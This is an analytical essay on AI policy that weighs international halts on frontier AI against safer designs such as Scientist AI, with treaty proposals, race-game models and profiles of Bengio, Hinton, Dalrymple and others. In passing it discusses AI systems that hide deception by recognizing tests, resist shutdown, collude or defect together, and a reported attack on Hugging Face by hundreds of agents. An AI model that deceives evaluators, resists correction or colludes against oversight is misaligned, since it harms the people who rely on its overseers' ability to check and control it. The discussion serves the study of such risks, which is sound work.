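Regulators could probably tell tools from agents when a known company runs the system on its own computers and keeps records. They couldn't once people had downloaded the network and were running it privately. Aguirre accepts that safety measures on freely available models are easy to remove, and he wants strong restrictions on what developers may release. His plan would also limit how capable the available models become by overseeing computing power. These measures are essential because classifying a system as a tool doesn't prevent people from adding the missing autonomy.

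The market has also moved toward agents since he wrote the essay. In 2025, according to TWiT, Aguirre could still say that AI systems mostly "sit there until you ask them to do something". A government that adopted his rule now might have to make companies withdraw products they already sell, which is politically much harder than banning something nobody has built.

### Bengio's treaty terms

In the April 2026 interview with Wiblin, Bengio outlined what he called the simplest form of treaty. Countries that develop advanced AI would agree to:

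1. develop it safely, using techniques such as Scientist AI or anything else that comes with strong assurances;
2. not use it to dominate other countries economically, politically or militarily;
3. share its benefits.

Unlike the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, this treaty would let countries keep working toward very powerful AI as long as they used a safe design. It would also address the concentration of power, which neither a halt nor a safer design can prevent on its own. Sharing the benefits could make the other two promises easier to keep, because a country has less reason to race if it will receive part of the gains anyway.

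Inspectors would find some of these promises easier to check than others. They could read training code to see whether it rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. But economic domination has no clear boundary. If one country's AI lets its factories undercut everyone else's, that country might have broken the treaty or simply made better products.

Bengio would ideally include the whole world, but he suggests starting with a group of countries (initially democracies, according to the podcast's summary). That would be easier to negotiate than a global treaty, but it wouldn't bind China at first. Members that accepted slower progress could fall behind a rival that had made no commitments.

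As a more immediate step, he also asked companies not to use AI systems they can't trust to design the next generation. This would be a narrow halt. Companies could keep training new models, but they couldn't automate AI research until there was very strong evidence that the AI doing it was not deceptive. Ordinary testing would not be enough, because a deceptive system might recognize the test.

### How would a halt end?

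The 2025 statement would keep its prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety, but doesn't define consensus or say who would judge it. The draft by Scher and colleagues is more specific. It suggests these conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving the problems they work on.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
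- Strong controls prevent misuse and stop the technology from spreading.
- A globally monitored project exists to develop the technology cautiously.

Governments could add conditions to address problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power. The agreement would have no end date, but its members would review it every three years.

Scientists would advise on relaxing the rules, but the United States and China could each veto any change that did so. This protects the halt if one government becomes impatient, but it also lets either country prolong the halt for reasons unrelated to safety, for example because it expects the other to benefit more when development resumes.

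Consensus is also a much weaker standard than Russell's limit. Imagine a panel on which 95% of the experts see no risk and 5% put the chance of extinction at 20%. Most people would call that broad consensus, but the average estimate is

0.05 × 20% = 1%

and even spread over a century, that is 10,000 times Russell's looser limit. A government would have to choose between the two standards, because evidence that satisfied one could fall far short of the other.

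Approval would depend heavily on who the judges were. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, so a panel that included him and required unanimity might never approve anything. A panel of people who share LeCun's view might approve a design almost immediately. The group behind the International AI Safety Report has relevant experience, but Bengio leads it, and he could hardly judge his own design.

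Of the three designs, guaranteed safe AI comes closest to supplying the right kind of evidence, because it aims to produce a number and a proof that others can check. It could probably justify exceptions for narrow systems well before anyone could justify superintelligence. Scientist AI's formal bound depends on quantities that nobody can yet calculate. The theorems about assistance games describe ideal players, so a panel would still need evidence that a trained network behaves like one.

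The draft's conditions for ending the halt also conflict with its restrictions. Scher and colleagues want a record of success in alignment, but they expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems more capable than the halt allows. Years of success with weaker models would be encouraging but not conclusive. The rest of the evidence would have to come from the cautious joint project, so the halt would have to be partly lifted before anyone knew whether lifting it was safe.

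The agreement might also end without any evidence of a violation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders could fear a rival's secret project enough to consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

### Could a halt block the safer designs?

Bengio says that a Scientist AI at frontier scale would cost billions of dollars. The prices and speeds that Scher and colleagues use give a rough idea of how much computation that could mean. At $500,000 for 16 chips, $1 billion buys 2,000 such sets, each performing about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. In 100 days, they would perform

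2,000 × (1.6 × 10¹⁶) × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations

or about 280 times the draft agreement's ceiling of 10²⁴. The training run would reach the ceiling in less than nine hours. Newer chips do more work for the same price, so the true gap could be larger.

The draft's restrictions on research would be a separate obstacle, and they can extend to approaches other than today's neural networks. If Bengio is right that Scientist AI would be more capable than current models, his project could be the kind of research that the agreement restricts. Inspectors would treat a new method in any training run that needs approval as evidence of forbidden research.

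The cap would affect the other designs less. Researchers have tested assistance games mostly in small simulated worlds, using far less computing power than any of the limits would allow. The gatekeeper approach needs a powerful AI to write proofs, but people could keep running existing models, some of which already write difficult proofs.

Supporters of a halt can offer several ways around the conflict.

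**Work on small models.** LawZero's first planned experiments would use models with fewer than 10 billion weights. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text. A model with 10 billion weights and 200 billion tokens therefore takes

6 × (10 × 10⁹) × (200 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10²² operations

and with 10 trillion tokens it takes 6 × 10²³. Both are legal under the draft, but both need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. LawZero could also continue training a larger existing model with up to 10²³ operations, which for a model with 100 billion weights allows about 170 billion tokens. That is enough to test whether the new objective reduces deception. It isn't enough to show that the method still works at 280 times the ceiling.

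Scientist AI might qualify for one of the draft's exceptions to the ceiling, but its supporters would have to show that it is safe before training the model that would provide the best evidence. Other companies would also have a strong incentive to describe their projects as Scientist AI. Inspectors could catch some of them by reading the training code, but they would also have to guard the finished network to stop anyone from turning it into an agent.

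Governments could allow one supervised joint project to test a safer design at frontier scale, in a secure facility with inspectors from several countries. Scher and colleagues already include a joint project among their conditions for ending the halt, and it could start earlier if its only purpose were to test a safer design. A single project would avoid a race and keep the network in one place. But it would also give a few governments control of the world's most capable AI, and Bengio wants that control spread widely.

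The most promising compromise is probably to raise the ceiling in steps, which the draft already allows. If each step were tenfold and required new evidence that the design was still honest and controllable, three steps would be enough for the training run in the example. Researchers could check their predictions against the results at each step instead of extrapolating by a factor of 280 at once. But this works only if problems appear gradually. If the hardest ones emerge suddenly at some level of capability, as Scher and colleagues fear, a design could pass the first two steps and fail disastrously at the third.

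## How have individual scientists weighed the two remedies?

A government that limited AI would rely on scientists to tell it when to relax the limits, and several of the obvious advisers have their own designs to promote. A scientist who thinks they have found a safe way to build AI might stop asking others to wait. These scientists have taken public positions on both remedies at known dates, which allows a rough check of whether this has happened.

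| Who | Safer design | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Founded a center for "provably beneficial" AI in 2016 | 2023 pause; 2025 prohibition |
| Max Tegmark | Argued for provable safety in 2023 | 2023 pause; 2025 prohibition |
| Yoshua Bengio | Proposed Scientist AI and founded LawZero in 2025 | 2023 pause; 2025 prohibition; call to slow down in 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Proposed AI that cares for people in 2025 | 2025 prohibition; slower pace and approval before release in 2026 |
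| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Worked mainly on design until about 2020 | Campaign for a halt since 2023 |
| David Dalrymple | Has worked on guaranteed safety since 2022 | Counted on worldwide limits until 2025, then gave up on a general slowdown |

### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio is the most useful case because he asked for a pause before he had a design to offer. *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Bengio felt "desperate" three years earlier and had no idea how anyone could fix the problem. He signed the open letter calling for a pause in March 2023 and launched LawZero in June 2025. If having a design made him less interested in limits, the change should have appeared after the launch.

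In September 2025, Yoshua Bengio briefed the UN Security Council and spoke in favor of international red lines against unacceptable AI risks. According to the UN record of the meeting, he warned that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years. A month later, he signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

In January 2026 he told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because of LawZero's work. He was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals, and increasingly confident that they could do it in a reasonable number of years. But he said a technical solution would not be enough, because the wrong people could turn even a safe method into "a tool of domination". LawZero had just appointed a board, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari, to help decide whom to work with and how to share the results.

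Bengio addressed the Security Council again on 23 September 2026 and asked for binding rules. Under these rules, no company or country would be allowed to develop a system that could cause large-scale harm, and developers would need a license, liability insurance and proof of safety before they train or deploy a system. The rules would amount to a halt for any system that can't meet that standard. In the published text, Bengio didn't directly ask for a slowdown. He said of the AI companies, "They’ve told us they would slow down if they could. They can", and then warned that nobody should count on them to do so. In the same speech he said he was confident that people can create AI that demonstrably stays under their control.

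Bengio was blunter two weeks later in *'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to AI company staff that the news site Transformer published on 8 October. He writes, "We need to slow down," and says that no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable. He also writes that he has "never been more confident" that LawZero is on a path to AI that remains under human control, but says it lacks time and people.

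These positions are compatible if the safe design is feasible but unfinished. Suppose it needs five more years and a dangerous system is three years away. Slowing frontier development so that the dangerous system takes six years would let the safe design arrive first. The same slowdown would achieve much less if the design needed thirty years, and nobody would need the extra time to finish the design if it were ready next year. Growing confidence in the design can therefore make a temporary slowdown more valuable, at least until the design is nearly done.

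Bengio also doubts that sufficient regulation will arrive in time. In the letter, he recalls the 1946 American offer to put atomic weapons under international control, which collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. Safer designs and limits on development would each still be worth having if the other failed.

Bengio's consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone whose design is behind has less reason to drop the demand for limits than someone whose design is already on sale. LawZero is far behind the leading companies, so a slowdown would help it catch up, and the October letter is partly a recruitment appeal. That doesn't make Bengio insincere, and he demanded a pause two years before LawZero existed.

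### Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark

Russell had been promoting a safer design for about seven years when he signed the 2023 letter. Bove reports that in February 2026 Russell said governments that let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" were guilty of "a total dereliction of duty".

Russell's proposal for a safer design seems to strengthen his demand for a halt, because someone who saw no alternative to today's AI might be more willing to put up with it.

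Tegmark makes a similar connection. Six months after the 2023 letter, he argued that provable safety is the only path to controllable AI, which would mean that nobody should build a powerful system without a proof. But his example is little evidence of whether designers lose interest in limits, because he leads the Future of Life Institute, which ran both campaigns, and he could hardly abandon them quietly. According to Goldman, the institute also helps fund LawZero, so it supports work on safer designs as well as a halt.

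### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton didn't sign the 2023 letter. He left Google that May to speak freely about the risks, and explained at the time that the Chinese would keep working on AI if Americans stopped. He still thinks nobody can really stop AI development, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of a 6 October 2026 podcast interview. One reason he gives is the economic interests behind AI. He also thinks AI is too valuable in science, medicine and education for people to refuse it.

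Hinton can consistently hold that view and have signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, because the prohibition covers only one kind of AI and a person can support a rule while doubting that governments will adopt it. He draws roughly this distinction himself. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports that in September he called Amodei's warning sensible and said it would be foolish to build systems smarter than people before anyone knows how to control them.

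*‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, a week after the podcast, he compared the danger to a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would board. The comparison supports a halt, but it assumes that people can refuse the risk. If AI development can't be stopped, everyone already faces that risk, and the useful questions are how fast development goes and who inspects it.

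Hinton's practical proposals are mostly about inspection. He wants developers to prove that a frontier system is safe before they release it, as drug companies must, and he thinks there may be only a year or two left to set this up. On 13 October he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack, and to record when containment fails. Containment standards could also cover internal tests, which approval before release would miss.

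His preferred design is much less developed than the other three. In August 2025, two months before he signed the call for a prohibition, he told an industry conference that AI should have something like maternal instincts. He reasoned that a mother and her baby are the only example he knows of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He admitted he didn't know how to build this.

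EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* reports that Hinton repeated the idea at a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, but questioned whether such concern would last in systems that can rewrite their own code. One possible answer is that a system that cared about people would not want to remove that care, just as few mothers would take a pill that made them indifferent to their children. But for the same reason, a system that cared about something slightly wrong would keep that error when it rewrote its code.

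In November, Kennedy (2026) quoted him in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* as saying that people are "not putting nearly enough effort" into working out how to share the planet with a superintelligent AI. He wants both more research on design and slower development, and nothing in his public statements suggests that he sees one as a replacement for the other.

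### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The institute first pursued safer design and later came to favor a halt to frontier development. Yudkowsky helped found it in 2000 to build superintelligence, then became convinced that superintelligence would be deadly unless somebody first worked out how to make it safe. For most of the next two decades, its researchers looked for the mathematics of a safe design.

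One problem they worked on was how to build an agent that would let people correct it or shut it down, without giving it a reason to cause its own shutdown. In 2015 Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues examined ways to do this, but none of the proposals they considered met all their requirements. By the end of 2020, the institute's leaders had concluded that their main research push of the previous few years had largely failed.

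Yudkowsky refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too little. In *Time* magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. In January 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It thought that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that an international agreement to stop was the best remaining hope.

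The timing of the institute's campaign for a halt doesn't show that confidence in a design had been holding its leaders back. They put little effort into a halt while they had hope for a design, and started campaigning after they lost it, which looks like the worry about moral hazard in reverse. But more than two years passed between the loss of hope and the campaign, and in the meantime ChatGPT had made politicians willing to discuss the subject. The institute gave this change in public attention as one of its reasons for the new strategy. A campaign for a worldwide halt in 2015 would probably have failed however the institute's leaders felt about their research.

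### David Dalrymple

Dalrymple, lead author of the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, has moved in the opposite direction. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a mid-2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said that all his work from 2022 until 2025 assumed international coordination, in which everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would have to use his method or an equivalent one.

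The design needed that assumption because it limits a boxed AI to a small share of the economy. Dalrymple would give such an AI only problems with a single provably best answer, which he estimates account for about 5 to 12% of GDP. A company that accepted this restriction when its rivals did not would leave the rest of the market to them.

He no longer thinks the coordination is politically feasible. He points to a reported Chinese effort to do without the chipmaking machines that only ASML can supply, a bottleneck that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on. Even if the effort fails, he argues, China's leaders have enough reason to expect success that they won't agree to slow down. He also thinks that success in aligning ordinary models has made an agreement harder to reach. Governments would readily agree to stop if everyone put the chance of catastrophe at 50% or more, but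 each now fears a rival's secret project more than its own AI.

His own fear has declined too. Since OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, he has questioned new language models to see whether they are becoming wise. The answer was no until 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4 seemed to be heading in the right direction. Most later models have seemed better still, though he thought two of Anthropic's were steps backward.

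Dalrymple explains the improvement by citing experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code began to behave badly elsewhere, for example by praising Hitler. He infers that good and bad traits are linked inside a model, so that training one virtue improves the others. He also expects companies to correct their mistakes, because a misaligned product doesn't sell. He said his "P doom", his estimate of the chance of catastrophe, "is less than 5% now".

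The experiments suggest that traits spread from one situation to another, but they don't show that a model that seems wise in conversation will act well when nobody is watching. According to Bengio's incentive argument, developers can't tell a model that only seems wise from one that will also act well unobserved. Dalrymple acknowledges that he relies more on his own impressions than on the empirical evidence, which he called significant, but "not as significant as my non empirical vibes".

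He also has an answer for models that occasionally betray their users, which is to have many AI systems work together and check one another. Suppose that 20 systems decide by majority vote and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of defecting on a given day. If they fail independently, the chance that exactly 11 defect on the same day is

167,960 × 0.001¹¹ × 0.999⁹ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻²⁸

and the chance of a larger majority is smaller still. But if all 20 share a flaw and defect together, the daily chance is 1 in 1,000, which comes to about 31% over a year. Dalrymple thinks that giving the systems different instructions is probably enough to prevent this, and that using models from several companies would add protection. The hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face are a reason to doubt that AI systems will reliably restrain one another.

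Dalrymple's figure of less than 5% also leaves out outcomes that other people would call catastrophic. He puts the chance of a "somewhat dystopian concentration of power" at 20 or 30% and counts it separately. He considers it "100% inevitable" that biological humans will gradually lose power over the next century or so, and doesn't think this is necessarily bad. The Singapore Consensus would count an irreversible handover as loss of control, so Dalrymple and the scientists who want a halt differ partly in what they are trying to prevent.

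He also does not think the remaining risk is acceptable. He called 5% "quite a lot of doom for humanity to be taking on", and said that people much better at coordinating would not be in this race. Spread over a century, 5% is about 0.05% a year, or 50,000 times the looser end of Russell's limit. He still supports narrower limits, such as an agreement between the United States and China to keep their most advanced models behind safeguards instead of letting anyone download them.

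Dalrymple gave up on a slowdown because he thinks nobody will agree to one, and he worries less about going without one because ordinary AI looks safer to him than it did. His own design had not succeeded. He said that it would need to have been ready by now to prevent the danger he originally had in mind, and he expects only some useful tools by the end of 2027.

He acknowledged that a big warning shot, "genuinely different from misuse", could change his mind. The Hugging Face attack arguably qualifies, but it didn't lead to an agreement to slow down. That outcome fits his pessimism about politics better than his optimism about AI.

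### How much the cases prove

Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Hinton all kept demanding limits after they had backed a safer design. That is enough to refute the claim that one commitment always drives out the other, but it says little about how often this happens. Even if the four were a random sample of scientists with a design to promote, a true dropout rate as high as 53% would still produce a result like this one time in twenty, because

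(1 − 0.53)⁴ ≈ 0.05

These four scientists are also not a random sample, because all are well known partly for warning about AI. A scientist who found a promising design, felt reassured and went back to work would probably never be listed with them. Their positions are not independent either, since Bengio, Russell and Tegmark wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper with Dalrymple, and Tegmark's institute organized the statements that the others signed.

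Each person's expectations about timing seem to explain their position better than whether they back a safer design. The institute thinks safety research needs far longer than the race allows, so it wants an open-ended halt. Bengio thinks it needs some years, so he wants to slow development. Dalrymple thinks ordinary methods are nearly adequate and no agreement is available, so he plans for a race. This pattern is plausible, but it is easy to find a pattern in six cases after the fact.

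No one in the group has finished a design yet, either. Someone who believes the problem is solved and has a product to sell would probably be most tempted to drop the demand for limits. Amodei is closer to that position than any of the six, and he wants a slower pace but rejects a halt. He was already skeptical of a pause in 2023, though, so his case doesn't show that confidence in his company's methods changed his mind.

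## Does the prospect of safer AI weaken support for limits?

The scientists who back safer designs have mostly kept asking for limits. But developers, politicians, donors and voters have more say in whether governments adopt limits, and they may be less willing to support them if they hear that a fix is coming.

Critics worry about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when people expect protection against its consequences. The prospect of a safer design could undercut limits in four ways:

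- Developers take more risk because they expect the design to protect them.
- Politicians wait for the design instead of passing a difficult law.
- Donors and researchers put money and time into the design that would otherwise have gone into campaigning.
- Companies cite their safety work to justify carrying on.

### What reassurance could cost

Take ten frontier projects with the same independent risks as the ten developers in the earlier example, 2% each and 18.3% in total. A safer design that halves the risk of every project brings the total down to 9.6%. But suppose the news reassures investors and governments so much that the number of projects doubles. The total is then

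1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18.2%

which is almost exactly where it started, even though each project is twice as safe.

| Risk per project | A limit allows only three projects | Ten projects | Reassurance leads to twenty projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (conventional design) | 5.9% | 18.3% | 33.2% |
| 1% (safer design) | 3.0% | 9.6% | 18.2% |

The highest figure, 33.2%, is for a world where people relax before the design works. That is a real possibility, because all of the main designs are unfinished and can't yet protect anyone, though they can already reassure people.

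Giving up a limit in exchange for a safer design can also raise the risk. In the table, the risk is 5.9% with the limit alone, 9.6% with the safer design alone, and 3.0% with both.

But the result depends on the doubling, which is an invented figure. If reassurance led to only two extra projects, the total with the safer design would be 11.4%, and the design would still be well worth having.

### A race in which precautions slow you down

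Most of the work on how developers might respond to safer technology consists of mathematical models. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give a simple one with these assumptions:

- There are *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
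- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions cost a team some of its speed.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/μ. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the two are equal, at

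*s* = μ ÷ (*en*)

and the risk of disaster is 1 − *s*. (If μ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.)

With μ at 1 and two teams that consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), the risk of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. If the two teams minded losing only half as much (*e* = 0.5), they would take every precaution and the risk would be zero.

Knowing more about one another can make the teams less careful, because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. If μ is 2 and there are two bitter rivals, the risk is zero when neither knows its own capability or the other's, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both.

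A safer design could raise μ, this model's measure of how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If developers can make an AI system safe without slowing down, they gain little by skipping precautions. Armstrong and colleagues recommend directing research toward such approaches. With two bitter rivals, raising μ from 1 to 1.5 cuts the risk from 50% to 25% and also makes the teams more careful, which is the opposite of moral hazard. But if the better technology attracts a third team, the risk returns to 50%.

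In the model, teams can't choose to wait, although that option is essential to the debate about limits. Each team makes one decision about safety, and then one team wins.

### When safety improvements backfire

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models a race in which two states can wait before using a new technology. Each wants to be the first to gain a decisive advantage from it. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up after each round. In every round, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build or, from level 2 on, use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version offers a better chance of victory but a greater risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without risk.

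In one of their examples, enmity between two states is fairly low and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time, both states hold back, and they use the weaker version only if the state that is behind catches up. If the chance is below about 17%, both use the most powerful version immediately.

Suppose researchers reduce that version's chance of disaster per use from 22% to 15%. With the example's settings, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 16%, because the lower risk per use leads both states to stop waiting. Even if researchers cut the chance per use to 5%, the lowest value the example allows, the overall risk would still be about 5%.

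Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. They reserve "moral hazard" for cases where someone else bears the harm. This is also partly true of AI, since a company would bear only a small share of the harm from a worldwide catastrophe.

The result reverses if the competitors were not holding back. States that hate each other enough will use the most powerful version even when it is very dangerous, so making it safer reduces the risk. The model therefore gives the most reason to worry about safety research when rivals are only mildly hostile and already being careful, even though that situation sounds the most reassuring.

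Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a related model by Trager and colleagues, considers it highly unlikely in practice that a safety breakthrough would do net harm. Net harm would require an improvement that helps at every level of performance, plus a particular formula for who wins the race. The group compares the usual effect to that of seat belts and bicycle helmets, which lose some of their benefit when people take more risks but rarely all of it. It thinks competition could make the loss larger for AI, and perhaps eliminate the benefit.

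The same group points out that companies already building the most powerful systems they can cannot respond to a safety improvement by building more powerful ones. This suggests that a safer design would do the most good while companies are racing at nearly full speed, and less if they had started to hold back out of fear, as several of their leaders said in September 2026 that they wanted to. Good news about safety could undo such a voluntary slowdown, but a legal cap would still apply, at least until politicians changed it.

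### Can fear keep companies from racing?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, below a firm's top speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could occur that would end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

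In the simplest version, the disaster rate is a constant λ whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. If the firms start level with each other and with safety research, there are three possibilities:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and neither can rely on the other to keep pace with safety research.
- If λ is between that and (1 − *g*)α, either racing or pacing can last.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing can last, but a permanent race can't, because a firm would do better by slowing down.

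Suppose that α is 40% a year, β is 20% and *g* is 0.5. The two thresholds are then 10% and 20% a year. With a disaster rate of 25%, the firms can settle into pacing, and the actual risk is zero because neither gets ahead of safety research. Now a better design reduces the rate to 8%. The firms race, and over ten years the chance of disaster is

1 − *e*⁻⁰·⁸ ≈ 55%

(here *e* is the mathematical constant). The technology is three times safer and the world is much more dangerous.

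Faster safety research has the opposite effect. If *g* rises to 0.9, the thresholds fall to 2% and 4%, and the firms can pace even at a disaster rate of 8%, because they have less to gain from racing when safety research moves almost as fast as they can move. A real design remedy would probably both make each system less dangerous and help safety research keep up, so we can't tell from the model alone which effect would be larger.

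Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their unreleased models, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once, so they can't reward a rival for slowing down.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, examines trust. It notes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and that Amodei agreed. In the model, a firm facing high risk wants to stop as long as its rival stops too. But if each firm thinks the other is likely enough never to stop, both race until disaster strikes. A company convinced that its own design was safe could become a rival that would never stop, even if nobody else shared its confidence.

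These results depend on the assumption that firms understand the risk and respond sensibly. An experiment with human players suggests that position in the race matters too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants could advance one step per round safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Their appetite for risk did not fully explain their choices. They also responded to falling behind and to their opponent's moves, and those who began with unsafe choices tended to keep making them.

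If companies behave like the players in these simple games, one that is losing may cut corners whatever it believes about the danger, and reassurance would change its behavior less than the models predict. But players have much less at stake than a chief executive, and those who saw the safe option labeled as safe did not have to judge whether a new design worked.

### Do politicians use it as a reason to wait?

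Funding research is politically easier than restricting a profitable industry, so a government could pay for a safer design and think it had dealt with the problem. Canada and Germany have put a large sum into LawZero, but there is no evidence that either would otherwise have imposed a halt.

In the United States, President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and the reasons he gave had nothing to do with safer AI designs.

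A voluntary agreement about safety could still make it easier for politicians to avoid limiting the pace of development. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan (2026) describes it in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* as a commitment to four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on speed.

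Gan's model shows what could be lost if governments accepted such an agreement in place of a speed limit. It covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies racing each other get through this period in 18 months. A common rule that served their joint interests would stretch it to 69 months, which gives safety researchers much more time to learn. The model produces these results:

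| What the three companies do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Race, with 5% of computing power going to safety research | 75% |
| Race, with a rule that 25% must go to safety research | 53.6% |
| Follow a common rule on the pace of research | 4.1% |

The 75% is an assumption from a published scenario, so the table is not a forecast. Gan also leaves out benefits to customers, so the model is not a full comparison of costs and benefits. Within the model, though, increasing the share for safety research fivefold achieves far less than slowing down, because each company still gains as much as before by arriving first.

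In Gan's calculations, adding companies raises the total risk if each newcomer brings its own fixed hazard, roughly as in the example with twenty projects. The total rises even though each company may then devote less of its computing power to making its models more capable.

None of this shows that the accord replaced a real limit. Trump had rejected a slowdown about two weeks before the companies signed, so the accord may well have been the most anyone could get.

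### Would the money and people have gone to campaigning?

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *technical ai safety research plausibly increases p doom*, argues that people worried about AI should put more of their money and careers into policy and advocacy, ideally without cutting research. The argument is that nobody has to use the results of safety research unless a law requires it, so careful companies adopt the new safeguards and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them and eventually take the lead.

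This is a version of the adoption problem, and it doesn't depend on anyone feeling reassured. The author offers no data for it and suspects its weakest premise is that careful companies develop AI more slowly. That premise is open to doubt, since the author also says that the leading companies have similar capabilities despite different attitudes to safety.

Most of LawZero's known funding comes from governments, which don't usually pay people to campaign for new laws, so little of that money would have gone to a campaign for a halt. Such a campaign could more plausibly lose private donations, because the same donor could support either it or LawZero.

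In his October letter, Bengio encouraged employees of the frontier companies to join LawZero and similar groups. Those who do so leave companies that build frontier AI, so the move doesn't take them away from campaigns to restrain it. One reader of the forum essay suspected that many researchers concentrate on technical work because they find it interesting. If so, they would probably be reluctant to lobby, and campaigns lose less to technical work than the number of researchers suggests.

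### Do companies use safety work as an excuse?

Bengio writes in the same letter that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Safety work can also serve that goal without anyone being dishonest. For example, a method that stops a chatbot from insulting customers makes it both safer and possible to sell.

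He also recalls telling himself for years that any catastrophic risks from AI were remote and that other people would find solutions in time. He now considers this motivated reasoning that let him continue the work he loved. This is the clearest first-hand account in the debate of how the hope of a future fix can influence someone's choices, but it is one person's recollection, in a letter meant to persuade others to change jobs.

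The letter also quotes a different account from Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left the industry in September. He described colleagues who thought there was a decent chance that everything would spiral out of control, but who had accepted that the race was happening and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible. Safety work gave them something worthwhile to do in a race they didn't expect to stop, which could keep them in their jobs as effectively as reassurance would.

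But some employees see safety work as a reason for limits. The July petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, says society may need the option to gain time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight. On that view, a pause would be of little use unless it were spent on safety work, which might fail without enough time.

### Why an alternative can help a ban

People may accept a ban more easily if they can still have most of what they wanted from AI. The 2025 campaign to prohibit superintelligence presents its proposal this way. Hardin's press release says that supporters want controllable AI tools for specific problems in health, energy and education, rather than a general slowdown in AI development. Several signatories make a similar point. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls for the rapid development of AI that helps cure diseases, and the actor Stephen Fry says that getting the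 most out of AI does not require superintelligence.

This argument concerns substitutes for superintelligence, such as a tool that finds new drugs. If such a tool works, people have less reason to want superintelligence and would give up less under a ban, which should strengthen support for one. Moral hazard comes from designs meant to make superintelligence itself safe, which could weaken support by giving people a reason to expect that the ban will soon be unnecessary.

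LawZero could present Scientist AI as a system for research and forecasting that makes dangerous agents unnecessary. But Bengio and colleagues have also proposed using it to help build superintelligence safely, and an impatient government might pay more attention to that proposal.

Promising specialized tools is also risky, because they may not satisfy customers who want agents. If the tools turned out to be much less useful than advertised, support for a ban that relied on them could fall.

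### What people say they want

The Future of Life Institute released a national poll of Americans with the 2025 statement. According to Hardin, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and 5% supported the current situation, which the institute describes as unregulated development.

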